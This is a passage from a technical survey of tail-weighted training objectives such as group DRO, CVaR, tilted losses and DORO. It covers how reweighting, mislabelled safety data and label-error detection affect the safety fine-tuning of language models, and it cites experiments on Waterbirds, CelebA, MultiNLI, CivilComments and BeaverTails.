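| Training method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, usual settings | 60.0% | 41.1% | 65.7% |
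| Group DRO, usual settings | 76.9% | 41.1% | 66.4% |
| Mean, strong penalty on large parameters | 21.3% | 37.8% | – |
| Group DRO, strong penalty on large parameters | 84.6% | 86.7% | – |
| Mean, early stopping | 6.7% | 25.0% | 66.0% |
| Group DRO, early stopping | 86.0% | 88.3% | 77.7% |

*Accuracy on the worst group in the test data.*

With the usual settings, group DRO gained 17 points on Waterbirds, less than a point on MultiNLI and nothing on CelebA. The penalty and early stopping are both forms of regularisation, which here keeps the network from fitting every example. The objective then determines which examples the network fits poorly. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, training on the mean loss reduced the rare group's training accuracy to 35.7%, while group DRO kept its worst group at 97.5%.

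The differences within each pair of regularised rows overstate the advantage of group DRO, because regularisation made training on the mean loss much worse on the image tasks. Sagawa and colleagues also made a fairer comparison, choosing the best settings for each objective separately. Group DRO then raised worst-group accuracy from 63.7% to 91.4% on Waterbirds, from 47.8% to 88.9% on CelebA and from 66.4% to 77.7% on MultiNLI. For BERT, the gain came from early stopping, since a stronger penalty didn't help.

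Small groups are also easier to memorise. Even with the strong penalty, accuracy on the smallest Waterbirds group was 15.4 points lower on test data than on training data, compared with 1.0 point lower for the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore tried adding C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant. At C = 2, this adds 0.27 for a group of 56 and 0.03 for a group of 3,498, so training keeps emphasising the small group after its loss has fallen. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 84.6% to 90.5%.

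### Why the weights can stop mattering

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, prove that many reweighting methods end at the same solution as minimising the unweighted average loss. They consider any method that weights each example at every step and lowers the weighted average loss. The weights can change during training, so this class includes CVaR and group DRO as well as fixed oversampling.

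The simplest case is a linear model, which predicts θ · x for an input x and parameters θ, with the squared error as its loss. Each update is

new θ = θ − step size × Σ q_i × (prediction_i − target_i) × x_i

where q_i is the weight on example i. Every update is a combination of the training inputs x_i. The weights change the proportions, but they can't add a direction that the inputs don't contain. If no input is a combination of the others, exactly one setting of the parameters both fits all the examples and differs from the starting point by a combination of the inputs. Any weighting that brings the training loss to zero must therefore end there.

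Suppose a linear model starts at θ = (0, 0) and trains on a single example with input (1, 2) and target 5. Every update moves θ along the line through (0, 0) and (1, 2), so training ends at θ = (1, 2), where the prediction is 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5. The setting θ = (5, 0) would also fit the example, but training can't reach it, whatever weight the example has. With a small step size, doubling that weight only makes training faster.

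Zhai and colleagues guarantee that the training loss reaches zero by assuming a small learning rate and example weights that settle at positive values. CVaR doesn't meet the second condition because it gives no weight to examples outside the tail. But the CVaR of the loss is never below the mean loss, so if training brings the CVaR to zero, the mean also reaches zero and the result still applies.

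The result extends to very wide, fully connected networks, which behave almost like linear models during training. As the width grows, the difference between the predictions of the reweighted and mean-trained networks shrinks to zero if training continues indefinitely. A penalty for moving away from the starting parameters can change the end point only if it is strong enough to leave training errors. If the training loss still falls below a small number ε, the two networks' predictions differ by an amount of order √ε. This fits the experiments of Sagawa and colleagues, in which group DRO did best when the network could no longer fit all the training data.

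With cross-entropy, the parameters grow without limit because the loss approaches zero without reaching it. Zhai and colleagues prove that, under any weighting they study, a linear classifier still tends towards the boundary with the widest margin between the classes. To prove a similar result for wide networks with cross-entropy, they need to add a penalty. Language models are neither linear nor fully connected, and developers rarely train them to convergence, so the theorem is a reason for caution about long fine-tuning but doesn't predict what a short run will do.

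### Would fixed weights do as well?

Even when the weights matter, the constantly changing weights of group DRO may be unnecessary. Słowik and Bottou (2022), in *On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing*, prove that at any local minimum of the group-DRO objective there are fixed weights λ_g, none negative and summing to one, for which

Σ λ_g × (gradient of group g's loss) = 0

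The minimum is then a stationary point of a fixed weighted mean of the group losses, so a tiny change in the parameters leaves that mean almost unchanged. If no such weights existed, some small step would lower every group's loss, including the worst group's, so the point couldn't have been a local minimum. This argument needs smooth losses but not convex ones, so it can apply to neural networks.

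Fixed weights can still fail when the losses aren't convex, because a stationary point isn't always a minimum. In Słowik and Bottou's example, two groups have losses of tanh(1 + w) and tanh(1 − w), plus a very small multiple of w². The larger of the two losses is lowest at w = 0, but their equally weighted mean has a local maximum there. Słowik and Bottou suspect that such cases are uncommon in very large networks but say that this needs more evidence. The right weights also depend on the solution, so a developer can't calculate them in advance.

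With only a few groups, a developer can still try weighting them equally. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) tested two ways of doing this in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. One samples equally often from every group, and the other discards data until every group is the size of the smallest. They tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and ran each combination five times. They also added a fourth task, CivilComments, in which BERT identifies toxic online comments and the groups depend on whether a comment mentions an identity such as a religion.

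| Training method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 79.7 ± 3.7 | 85.5 ± 1.0 | 67.6 ± 1.2 | 61.3 ± 2.0 |
| Equal sampling from groups | 84.3 ± 1.8 | 87.6 ± 1.6 | 69.6 ± 1.0 | 72.0 ± 1.9 |
| Groups cut to equal size | 85.6 ± 2.3 | 89.1 ± 1.1 | 68.9 ± 0.8 | 71.8 ± 1.4 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 ± 1.1 | 87.1 ± 3.4 | 78.0 ± 0.7 | 69.9 ± 1.2 |

*Worst-group test accuracy in percent, with standard deviations across runs.*

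MultiNLI was the only dataset on which group DRO was clearly better than balancing. Sagawa and colleagues had also found group DRO better on MultiNLI, with 77.7% against 64.8% for equal sampling. The rarest MultiNLI group makes up 0.7% of the data, so sampling the six groups equally raises its share about 23 times. Sagawa and colleagues think this overemphasises the group at the expense of the others. Group DRO can reduce a group's weight once its loss has fallen. On CivilComments, the task closest to safety, both kinds of balancing scored about two points higher than group DRO, a difference within the noise.

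Training on the mean loss also worked much better here than in the earlier experiments, probably because Idrissi and colleagues searched more widely for good settings. Group DRO's lead over it fell from 41 points to 7 on CelebA and from 28 to 2 on Waterbirds. Comparing tail weighting with poorly tuned mean-loss training can therefore greatly exaggerate its benefit.

Discarding data until all groups are the same size makes training about seven times faster than group DRO, but it keeps only 224 of the 4,795 Waterbirds examples. A safety set with 20 examples of a rare failure would keep only 20 examples of everything else. Sampling the 20 more often avoids this loss but makes them easier to memorise. When Idrissi and colleagues removed early stopping and strong regularisation, average worst-group accuracy fell by 12.0 points with groups sampled equally often and 10.3 with group DRO, but only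 1.5 with groups cut to equal size.

LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, saw a similar decline when they fine-tuned BERT on CivilComments for a long time. They gave extra weight to toxic comments as a class, without using the finer groups. Worst-group accuracy collapsed during training, and they believe the model overfitted the smallest group of toxic comments. Well-timed early stopping appeared to prevent the collapse, as did discarding some non-toxic comments and then sampling the two classes equally.

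### When the model is too small

A small network can't fit every training example, so the example weights continue to matter, though not always for the better. In *Making Robust Generalizers Less Rigid with Loss Concentration*, Holland and Hamada (2024) tested SharpDRO, a method that adds a second gradient to the gradient of the mean loss. The second gradient emphasises the worst groups and is computed after a small shift in the parameters, to favour solutions that tolerate such shifts. Each group contained photographs at one of six noise levels, from none to severe.

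SharpDRO performed well with a wide residual network, but with a network of only two convolutional layers and two hidden layers, it was less accurate on all three image collections than training on the mean loss. Accuracy was averaged equally over the six noise levels, which should favour a method that stresses the worst of them. A small network may be unable to reduce the loss on very noisy pictures much, so giving them more weight would lower accuracy on the rest for little gain. But SharpDRO also differs from mean-loss training in its parameter shift, so the weighting may not be the only cause.

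Słowik and Bottou suggest a remedy for groups that are unavoidably hard. The developer first finds the lowest loss r_g that the model can reach when it trains on group g alone, and then minimises

maximum over groups g of (average loss in g − r_g)

A group whose loss can't improve no longer dominates the training objective. For safety data, this would also reduce the weight on a language in which refusals are simply longer. However, the method requires an extra training run for each group.

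### What carries over to language models?

Developers often fine-tune language models with LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains pairs of thin matrices added to them. This leaves far fewer parameters to train, but still many compared with the number of safety examples. For a frozen 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 pair has 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 parameters, and a model has many such matrices. The model could therefore still memorise a few thousand safety examples. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies loss weighting in the opposite case, where the developer retrains only the last layer and that layer has too few parameters to fit every training example.

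Short training is a better reason to expect the weights to matter. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small network on images of four digits, with 100 examples each of two digits and ten each of the other two. When trained on the mean loss, the network learned to tell the two common digits apart by step 40 but the two rare ones only by step 183. With extra weight on the rare digits, it learned all the distinctions by about step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, training on the mean takes about √R times as long to learn the rare distinctions, where R is how many times more examples the common classes have. Both methods reach the same end point. The step counts were measured on training images, so they show faster learning but not how well the network generalises.

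A KL penalty can also stop the weights from becoming irrelevant, depending on whether they multiply the penalty as well as the reward. If a prompt's weight w multiplies both, it cancels, and an unrestricted model has the same best solution for that prompt as before. If w multiplies only the reward, the exponent in the earlier formula for the odds of a harmful response changes from −Δ/β to −wΔ/β. With Δ = 2 and β = 0.5 as before, raising w from 1 to 2 increases the reduction in odds from a factor of 55 to about 3,000, though this calculation covers only the training prompts.

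There is little direct evidence from recent language models. *STaR-DRO* (Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues, 2026) used LoRA to train four Llama models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, to label messages between patients and clinicians. Training consisted of three passes through 1,268 sentences, the last two with group DRO. On the three smaller models, group DRO lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by an average of 1.9 points on the main categories compared with training on the mean loss. A modified version of group DRO improved the score on all four models. This version smooths each group's loss over time, caps the extra weight on hard groups and never reduces the weight on easy ones.

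Memorisation may not explain why ordinary group DRO did worse. The modified version gave an average validation loss 21.3% lower than training on the mean loss and 14.8% lower than ordinary group DRO. If both figures cover the same models, ordinary group DRO lowered validation loss by about 8% relative to training on the mean, whereas memorisation would usually raise it. Fodeh and colleagues instead point to noisy weights, which are likely when a batch holds as few as three examples.

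Other recent work is less relevant to this question. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) used group DRO to correct classifiers that had already learned a shortcut, which required an unusually strong penalty on large parameters to reduce overfitting. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) groups prompts by difficulty in reinforcement learning, which leaves the model less fixed text to memorise, though prompts can still repeat. None of these experiments measured rare harmful behaviour.

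### A general rule or a list of refusals?

Suppose a safety set includes three innocent-sounding questions about household cleaners that lead the model to give instructions for making chlorine gas. The model could learn which mixtures are dangerous and refuse any request for one, or it could learn to refuse just those three questions. Both would lower the training loss, and extra weight doesn't favour the general rule. Over 20 passes with a weight of 100, each question counts as much as 2,000 presentations at normal weight, which gives the model ample opportunity to memorise it.

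Idrissi and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small simulation. Each example had one feature that reliably indicated the right answer, a shortcut that was usually right, and 1,200 noise features. A model trained on the mean loss used the shortcut for the common cases and memorised the exceptions from the noise. A model trained on groups cut to equal size used the reliable feature. Sampling the groups equally often had the same effect, but only with careful early stopping.

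Cross-entropy on written refusals encourages another kind of memorisation. A model that always refuses a request can still have a high loss because it words its refusals in many ways. Its behaviour is already correct, so an objective that gives extra weight to high losses would only push it to memorise the particular wording paired with that prompt.

The choice of examples can matter more than their weights. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that training a model to behave well in ethical dilemmas resembling one of its evaluations lowered the rate of misbehaviour on that evaluation, but not on separate automated audits. Training on documents about the principles the model should follow, and on stories about AIs behaving admirably, improved its behaviour more generally, even though this material looked very different from the evaluation.

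The model's earlier training also matters. Zhai and colleagues conclude that the end point of training depends on the examples and the starting parameters, so they recommend more data or a better starting point. Anthropic first trained models on different statements of values and then fine-tuned them on identical examples of preferences about cheese. Afterwards, the models expressed different values on subjects such as art and transport, each matching its own statement. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a more direct change to training. The method finds an unwanted association in the parameters of a first LoRA run, then prevents the model from relying on that association more than it did before fine-tuning.

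A developer could check whether the model has learned a rule or memorised examples by testing it on the three training questions, rewordings of them, requests for other dangerous mixtures and harmless questions about cleaning. If the model improves only on the training questions, it has probably memorised them. If it also refuses the harmless questions, it has learned too broad a rule. The developer also needs examples held back from training to decide when to stop. In Idrissi and colleagues' experiments, choosing the stopping point and other settings by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy lowered group DRO's worst-group accuracy by 14.9 points. With only 20 known examples of a failure, holding back half leaves ten, so a single answer changes the measured failure rate by ten percentage points.

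## What do mislabelled examples do to a tail-weighted objective?

A tail-weighted objective gives extra weight to examples with high losses, and a wrong label raises the loss just as a real failure does. If an annotator marks a harmful answer as safe, a well-behaved model gives that answer a low probability, so the example has a high loss. Training then pushes the model towards the harmful answer, and the extra weight strengthens the push.

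The safety set of 100 examples had 95 easy examples with a loss of 0.1 and five real failures with a loss of 3.0. Suppose five of the easy examples now have wrong labels and a loss of 5.0, which means that the model gives the answer in the data a probability of 0.7%. The weights become:

| Objective | Five wrong labels | Five real failures | 90 easy examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5% | 5% | 90% |
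| Tilted, t = 0.1 | 8% | 6% | 86% |
| Tilted, t = 1 | 79% | 11% | 11% |
| Tilted, t = 2 | 98% | 2% | 0.1% |
| CVaR, α = 20% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| CVaR, α = 10% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| CVaR, α = 5% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

At t = 1, the labelling errors cut the real failures' share of the weight from 49% to 11%. A larger t reduces it further, because each mislabelled example gets exp(2t) times the weight of a real failure. No positive t gives the failures more than about 14%, and at t = 2 they get less weight than they would under the mean.

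CVaR works better with mislabelled examples if α is large enough. When α is 10% or 20%, the mislabelled examples displace only easy examples from the tail, so the failures keep the weight they had without the errors. When α is 5%, the mislabelled examples displace the failures. Group DRO can also work if the failures have their own group and the errors are spread over the rest of the data, whose average loss is then only 0.36. But if the errors are concentrated in one language, that language may become the worst group.

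Mislabelled examples are a bigger problem when real failures are rarer. Suppose 250 of 5,000 examples have wrong labels and only one of the 5,000 is a real failure, with the same losses as before. At t = 2, the label errors reduce the failure's share of the weight from 6% to 0.007%, which is less than the 0.02% it gets under the mean.

These weights describe a single training step. To see where training might end, suppose the model can't tell a set of similar requests apart, and a share ε of the answers in the data are harmful ones marked safe. If the model gives the harmful answer a probability p below 50%, and α is at least ε, the CVaR is

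[ε × (−log p) + (α − ε) × (−log(1 − p))] / α

The CVaR loss over the worst fraction α of examples is lowest when the model gives the harmful answer with probability p = ε/α, capped at 50%, where ε is the share of wrong labels. With 5% wrong labels, the model gives the harmful answer 5% of the time under the mean loss, 25% under CVaR at α = 20%, and 50% at α = 10% or below. The tilted loss with tilt t is lowest when the odds of a harmful answer are (ε/(1 − ε)) raised to the power 1/(1 + t), so with the same 5% wrong labels, p is 19% at t = 1 and 27% at t = 2. A large network might instead memorise the individual wrong answers, which could limit the damage to those prompts.

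### How many labels in safety data are wrong?

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, searched 11 datasets of toxic comments and conversations for wrong labels. Their program converts each text to a vector, compares its label with the labels of the most similar texts, and flags the labels that fit worst. It flagged 7.0% of the labels in BeaverTails, 4.5% in the related SafeRLHF set, and 12.4% in Anthropic's Red-Team conversations. For example, annotators had given the label "unsafe" to a reply saying that nobody can legally hack Amazon, and "safe" to a list of insults for French people.

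The highest figure, 15.1% for Anthropic's Harmless data, is partly an artefact of how the data was labelled. Annotators only chose the less harmful of two conversations, and Zhu and colleagues labelled that one harmless even if both were harmful. A developer who treats preferred answers as safe demonstrations would make the same mistake. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) reports that 45% of the preferred answers in BeaverTails were labelled harmful.

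When a program flags a label as wrong, the flag is only a rough guide to whether it is. In Zhu and colleagues' study of a toxicity dataset, reviewers rechecked 1,000 flagged comments and 1,000 unflagged ones, and rejected 415 of the flagged labels and 189 of the unflagged ones. The program had flagged 4.8% of the dataset. At these rates, reviewers would reject about 20% of all the labels, and the program would have flagged only a tenth of those. The paper's "hit rate" of 69% is the same measure taken within the sample, and it is much higher because half the sample was flagged. Toxicity is partly a matter of opinion, so some of the rejected labels reflect disagreement rather than error.

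Disagreement between annotators also suggests frequent errors. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) report in *BeaverTails* that their annotators agreed on 81.7% of safe-or-unsafe labels and 60.9% of rankings by harmlessness. If these are the chances that two annotators agree, and each makes mistakes independently, an annotator gets about 10% of the labels and 27% of the rankings wrong. A majority vote of three annotators would reduce the label error rate to about 3%. In *On the Safety of Conversational Models* (2021), agreement on the human-labelled data was only 0.37, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

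These error rates are similar in size to the tails researchers have used. Entesari and Fazlyab mainly used α = 5%, Liu and colleagues went as low as 10%, Chaudhary and colleagues used 20% and 40%, and Shao and colleagues trained on the worst half. If 7% of labels were wrong and had the highest losses, they would fill the whole tail at α = 5%, 70% of it at 10% and 14% at 50%. These figures are upper limits, because some wrong labels have low losses when the model makes the same mistake as the annotator. The experiments with small α also mostly ranked sampled responses, where the errors come from a reward model instead of an annotator.

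### When a model supplies the labels

Automatic labels can contain as many errors as human ones. In *On the Safety of Conversational Models*, the automatically labelled categories were 92% to 93% accurate. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) reports much worse results for Llama-Guard-3-11B-Vision, a safety classifier for text and images, which had a recall of 84% but a false-positive rate of 71%.

In reinforcement learning, a false alarm puts a safe response in the tail, and a missed harm keeps a dangerous response out of it. Suppose one response in 10,000 is harmful, and the scorer catches all of these but gives the same low score to 0.5% of safe responses. At α = 1%, false alarms make up half the tail and real harms 1%. This 50-to-one ratio is the same under the mean, but CVaR gives both groups a hundred times more weight, so training also suppresses the wrongly flagged safe responses much more strongly.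 If those responses are careful answers about dangerous subjects, the model will probably learn to refuse such questions.

A harmful response mislabelled as harmless gets no corrective weight at any α. If the scorer also gives it a high reward, the part of the objective that rewards good responses may make responses like it more common.

Reward models can acquire such errors from their own training data. If 27% of harmlessness rankings are wrong and the reward model is trained with a tail-weighted loss, many of the comparisons with the highest losses will be mislabelled. The reward model then learns most from its least reliable data, and its errors affect the language model trained on its scores.

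### Discarding the very worst examples

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, try to keep tail weighting while removing the wrong labels. Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a batch and compute each example's loss.
2. Sort the losses and discard a small fraction of examples with the highest ones.
3. Find the CVaR threshold η for the remaining examples.
4. Update the model on the remaining examples with losses above η, as in ordinary CVaR training.

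In the set of 100, discarding 5% removes exactly the five mislabelled examples, and at α = 5% the real failures get all the weight. Discarding only 3% leaves two mislabelled examples, which take about 41% of the weight, while discarding 10% removes the failures too. If the data contained no mislabelled examples, discarding 5% would remove all five failures. DORO therefore assumes that errors have higher losses than failures, and that the developer knows roughly how many errors there are. It also rounds the number of discarded examples down, so at a discard rate of 0.5%, it discards nothing from a batch of fewer than 200.

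The paper's first experiment used COMPAS, a set of 5,049 records for predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. CVaR training gave lower and less stable accuracy than training on the mean. Zhai and colleagues then removed 1,000 high-loss examples, 200 at a time, retraining the model between removals, and CVaR training became accurate and stable. When they flipped 20% of the remaining labels, CVaR training deteriorated again, while training on the mean hardly changed. The label flipping is stronger evidence that mislabelled examples harm CVaR training, because removing a fifth of the data could have helped by making the task easier.

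The DORO experiments used COMPAS, the CelebA photographs and the CivilComments toxicity task. They covered both CVaR and χ²-DRO, which weights each example by how far its loss exceeds a threshold.

| Training method | COMPAS | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 68.8 ± 0.2 | 53.9 ± 2.0 | 64.6 ± 2.5 |
| CVaR | 68.2 ± 0.3 | 66.4 ± 2.3 | 63.9 ± 4.4 |
| CVaR with DORO | 69.1 ± 0.1 | 72.2 ± 3.1 | 68.0 ± 2.1 |
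| χ²-DRO | 67.3 ± 0.6 | 67.8 ± 3.2 | 65.6 ± 1.5 |
| χ²-DRO with DORO | 69.2 ± 0.1 | 68.3 ± 1.8 | 67.2 ± 2.5 |

*Worst-group test accuracy in percent, with 95% confidence intervals.*

DORO raised worst-group accuracy in all six comparisons, but on CivilComments the gain over plain CVaR is within the noise. DORO also had an extra setting to tune. Zhai and colleagues chose the settings and stopping points by worst-group accuracy, which requires group labels that a developer may not have, and they found no satisfactory way to make these choices without such labels.

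On CelebA, worst-group accuracy peaked at a discard rate of 0.5% and fell at higher rates. Zhai and colleagues suggest that this rate is close to the true share of outliers, which would make CelebA much cleaner than the safety datasets. The best α was 25%, although the smallest group makes up only 0.8% of the data. If the same holds for safety data, the most useful tail may be far larger than the share of examples that show the failure it is meant to correct.

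### Why discarding can fail

Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, point out that DORO's guarantees apply to the exact minimum of its objective. Nobody has proved that the training steps reach this minimum or come close to it. The paper shows how the steps can fail even on a problem as simple as estimating a mean when some of the data are bad.

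In their counterexample, good data points come from a normal distribution around the origin in d dimensions with variance 1 in each. Bad points all lie at distance √d along the first axis. In many dimensions, nearly all the good points are also about √d from the origin, so distance from the origin alone doesn't distinguish them from the bad ones. The loss is the squared distance from the current estimate, and α is 100%, so DORO discards the points with the highest losses and averages the rest.

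In an example with d = 100 and 10% bad points, all at 10 on the first axis, the average of all the data is 1 on that axis, where the correct answer is 0. If training starts from this average, a bad point has a loss of 81 and a typical good point has a loss of about 101. DORO therefore discards good points, and the estimate moves further from the correct answer, from 1 to about 1.1.

A loss measures disagreement with the current model. If a model in safety training has already learned from many wrong labels, correct examples can have the highest losses, and DORO will discard them. Memorisation could have the same effect, because a mislabelled example has a low loss once the model has memorised its label.

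Li and colleagues offer an alternative that doesn't identify bad data by the loss. For a distribution shift, they consider the worst case when the inputs may move by a limited average distance ρ. For the models and losses they study, this worst case equals

mean loss + ρ × ζ × size of the parameters

where ζ is the steepest slope of the loss. To limit the influence of bad data, they replace an average of the training inputs at each step with a robust estimate. The estimator finds the direction in which the data vary most and reduces the weight of points that lie far out along it. In the example above, the variance along the first axis is 9.9 instead of 1, so the bad points become easy to detect.

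The resulting error grows only as the square root of the share of bad data and doesn't depend on the number of dimensions. But the proof assumes that the good inputs have limited variance in every direction, and it covers only generalised linear models with convex losses, such as logistic regression. Language models meet neither the linearity nor the convexity requirement. Even where the proof applies, the method protects against small shifts in the inputs but not against rare failures, because it doesn't give high-loss examples extra weight.

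### Giving high losses less weight

Another remedy is to give the tilted loss a negative t, which reverses the weighting. At t = −1, the five wrong labels in the set of 100 get 0.04% of the weight, compared with 5% when the objective is the mean loss. The five real failures get only 0.3%, so they also have little effect on training.

The earlier formula for a model that can't tell similar requests apart also applies when t is between −1 and 0. With 5% wrong labels and t = −0.5, the probability of a harmful answer falls from 5% to 0.3%. This negative tilt helps because most of the labels are right, but it would also discard a correct minority. In the earlier case of 99 ordinary requests and one dangerous one that looked identical, the model would refuse the dangerous request only 0.01% of the time, down from 1% with the mean loss.

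In *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk*, Aminian, Asadi and colleagues (2025) analyse negative tilts for losses that can be extremely large. They prove that, if the average squared loss is finite, a negative tilt lowers the expected loss by at most |t| times a bound on that average. For their best general guarantee in this case, t should shrink as 1/√n, where n is the number of examples. With 10,000 examples, the tilt would be around −0.01. They aim for a low average loss on new data, and such a mild tilt would hardly change the weights in the set of 100.

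Researchers call both directions "robust", which is confusing. In distributionally robust optimisation, the data are correct but the mix of cases may change, so a rare case could become common. The objective prepares for the worst reweighting of the data and stresses high losses. In robust statistics, some of the data are wrong, so the estimate should depend little on any extreme example. The formula for a positive tilt takes a maximum over reweightings, while the formula for a negative one takes a minimum:

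tilted loss at −s = minimum over q of [ Σ q_i × loss_i + (1/s) × KL(q ‖ equal weights) ]

Even methods designed for both distribution shift and bad data can emphasise the wrong examples. Li and colleagues examined an earlier outlier-robust form of DRO with the permitted shift set to zero. It should then reduce to ordinary protection against bad data, but it becomes a mixture of a CVaR and the highest possible loss. If the method allows for 5% bad data, the CVaR part leaves out the 5% of examples with the lowest losses.

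The same ambiguity affects preference optimisation. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*, list two existing methods for noisy preference data, rDPO and Dr.DPO. The first assumes that annotators reversed a known share ε of the pairs, and corrects the direct preference optimisation loss accordingly:

corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss as labelled − ε × loss with the pair reversed] / (1 − 2ε)

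The corrected loss, averaged over random label reversals, equals the loss on the correct labels. It also reduces the relative influence of pairs whose labels contradict the model's ranking. Under the ordinary loss, a pair that the model ranks against its label by a margin of three has about 20 times the gradient of a pair that it ranks in line with its label by the same margin. With the correction and a reversal rate of ε = 10%, the ratio is about six.

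Dr.DPO takes its name from distributionally robust optimisation, but it gives less weight to high-loss pairs. Its loss is −b × log(average of exp(−loss/b)), where b is a positive constant, which is the tilted loss with t = −1/b. If an annotator correctly rejected a dangerous answer that the model strongly prefers, the pair has a high loss, so Dr.DPO gives it less weight.

Yang and colleagues use "worst case" in another sense, to mean the most damaging small change to the model's parameters. Their method, ShaPO, finds the 1% of neurons most closely aligned with a direction that separates safe from unsafe responses, then trains the model to keep its preference loss low even under the worst such change to those neurons. They report that, on SafeRLHF data with deliberately flipped labels, ShaPO improved safety more than popular preference methods did, and that combining it with methods that correct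 for noise improved safety further. ShaPO doesn't require distinguishing labelling errors from the model's real failures, because it relies on the assumption that wrong labels do more damage when small parameter changes can greatly alter the model's behaviour.

If failures share a known feature, a developer could also group examples by that feature, then apply a negative tilt within each group and a positive tilt across groups. Correctly labelled examples would then have more influence than mislabelled ones within a group, and a group with high overall loss would still get extra weight. This requires most labels in every group to be correct, and most examples in the failing group to show the failure.

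### Comparing losses with a starting model

A loss that was high before training may mean something different from one that has just risen. In *TailSFT*, Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues (2026) use the change in loss to choose which examples to train on. They record each example's loss under the initial model. At every step, they drop the examples in the batch whose losses have fallen most from that initial value and train on the rest.

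TailSFT was meant to prepare models for reinforcement learning, which needs at least some correct answers among its samples. After supervised fine-tuning on code, OLMo-3 7B, a model with downloadable weights, solved 78.8% of MBPP+ programming problems at least once in 16 attempts with TailSFT and 74.7% without it. TailSFT lowered the share solved in a single attempt from 53.0% to 51.4%. Later reinforcement learning raised single-attempt accuracy by up to 3.9 points more when it started from a TailSFT model.

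This rule would probably do harm on mislabelled safety data, because it treats examples the model is slow to learn as worth learning. Suppose early training lowers the loss on the five real failures from 3.0 to 1.0, but on the five wrong labels only from 5.0 to 4.5, because the correct examples contradict them. TailSFT would drop the real failures first and keep training on the wrong labels.

Entesari and Fazlyab's degradation measure handles this case better. A mislabelled example whose loss is 5.0 both before and after fine-tuning has a degradation of zero, so it gets no extra weight. A new failure, whose loss rises from 0.1 to 3.0, has a degradation of 2.9. But a failure that earlier training never fixed also has a degradation of zero, so the measure can't distinguish it from a labelling error.

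A developer could look for those older failures by comparing the model's losses with those of a second model trained on a small, carefully checked dataset. If the second model has a loss of 0.2 on a real failure and 5.0 on a wrong label, training could greatly reduce only the failure's loss. This works only if the checked data teach the right response to that kind of failure. A failure unlike anything in the checked data would have a high loss under both models, just as a wrong label would.

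### Checking the tail by hand

A developer can have people read the examples with the highest losses to separate label errors from model failures, instead of relying on a formula. Chong, Hong and Manning (2022) found in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* that sorting examples by a large language model's loss detects label errors with high precision. The model should not have trained on the examples it ranks, since it might have memorised their labels.

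Detectors shouldn't automatically remove the examples they flag as mislabelled. Confident Learning, a common method that *Data filtering methods for training language models* (2026) describes, treats a label as wrong if a model trained on other data confidently predicts a different one. A model with a blind spot would confidently predict the wrong label, so the method would flag a correct one. *AQuA* (2023) warns that some methods for handling label noise can mistake outliers for errors and so prevent a classifier from learning from useful examples.

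Correcting labels automatically helps modestly on safety conversations. When Zhu and colleagues retrained BERT on BeaverTails labels corrected by their program, accuracy on examples where the old and new labels agreed rose from 91.6% to 92.1%. On the toxic comments that people had rechecked, BERT's F1 score rose from 47.3% to 53.9%. Both models were trained on a mean loss. Corrections might matter more for a tail-weighted objective, which gives wrong labels more influence, but Zhu and colleagues didn't test that.

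Human review also introduces errors. Suppose the worst 500 examples in a safety set of 5,000 include 250 wrong labels and 50 real failures, so failures make up 17% of those 300 examples. If one reviewer checks all 500 and is wrong 10% of the time, the reviewer leaves 25 wrong labels in place and mislabels five of the failures and 20 of the other 200 examples. That leaves 45 correctly labelled failures and 50 wrong labels, so the failures' share rises to only 47%. A majority vote of three reviewers would raise it to about 78% but require 1,500 judgements. When reviewers disagree because the guidelines are unclear, extra votes won't settle the question, and the developer has to decide what the model should do before training it with any objective.

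## How unstable is the training, and what does it cost in ordinary performance?

Tail-weighted training can be unstable even when the labels are correct. Each update depends on fewer examples than it would with the mean loss, so it is noisier. The model can also get worse on examples outside the tail with little or no effect on the objective, which can reduce ordinary performance.

### A few examples drive each update

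With a batch of 64 and α = 5%, CVaR puts all the weight on the worst 3.2 examples, so about three examples drive each update. The tilted loss gives every example some weight, and the comparable figure is the effective sample size:

effective sample size = 1 / Σ w_i²

The weights w_i sum to one. In the original set of 100, with five failures and no wrong labels, the effective sample size is 100 under the mean, 20 at t = 1 and 5.6 at t = 2. If the gradients vary independently and by similar amounts, the noise in their average is proportional to one over the square root of the effective sample size, so it is about four times larger at t = 2 than under the mean. The noise grows less if all the failures need the same correction.

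The number of failures also varies between batches. Batches of 64 from this set contain 3.2 failures on average, but about 4% contain none and another 4% contain seven or more. If the CVaR threshold η stays between the losses on easy examples and the losses on failures, a batch without failures produces no update, and a batch with seven produces an update more than twice the usual size.

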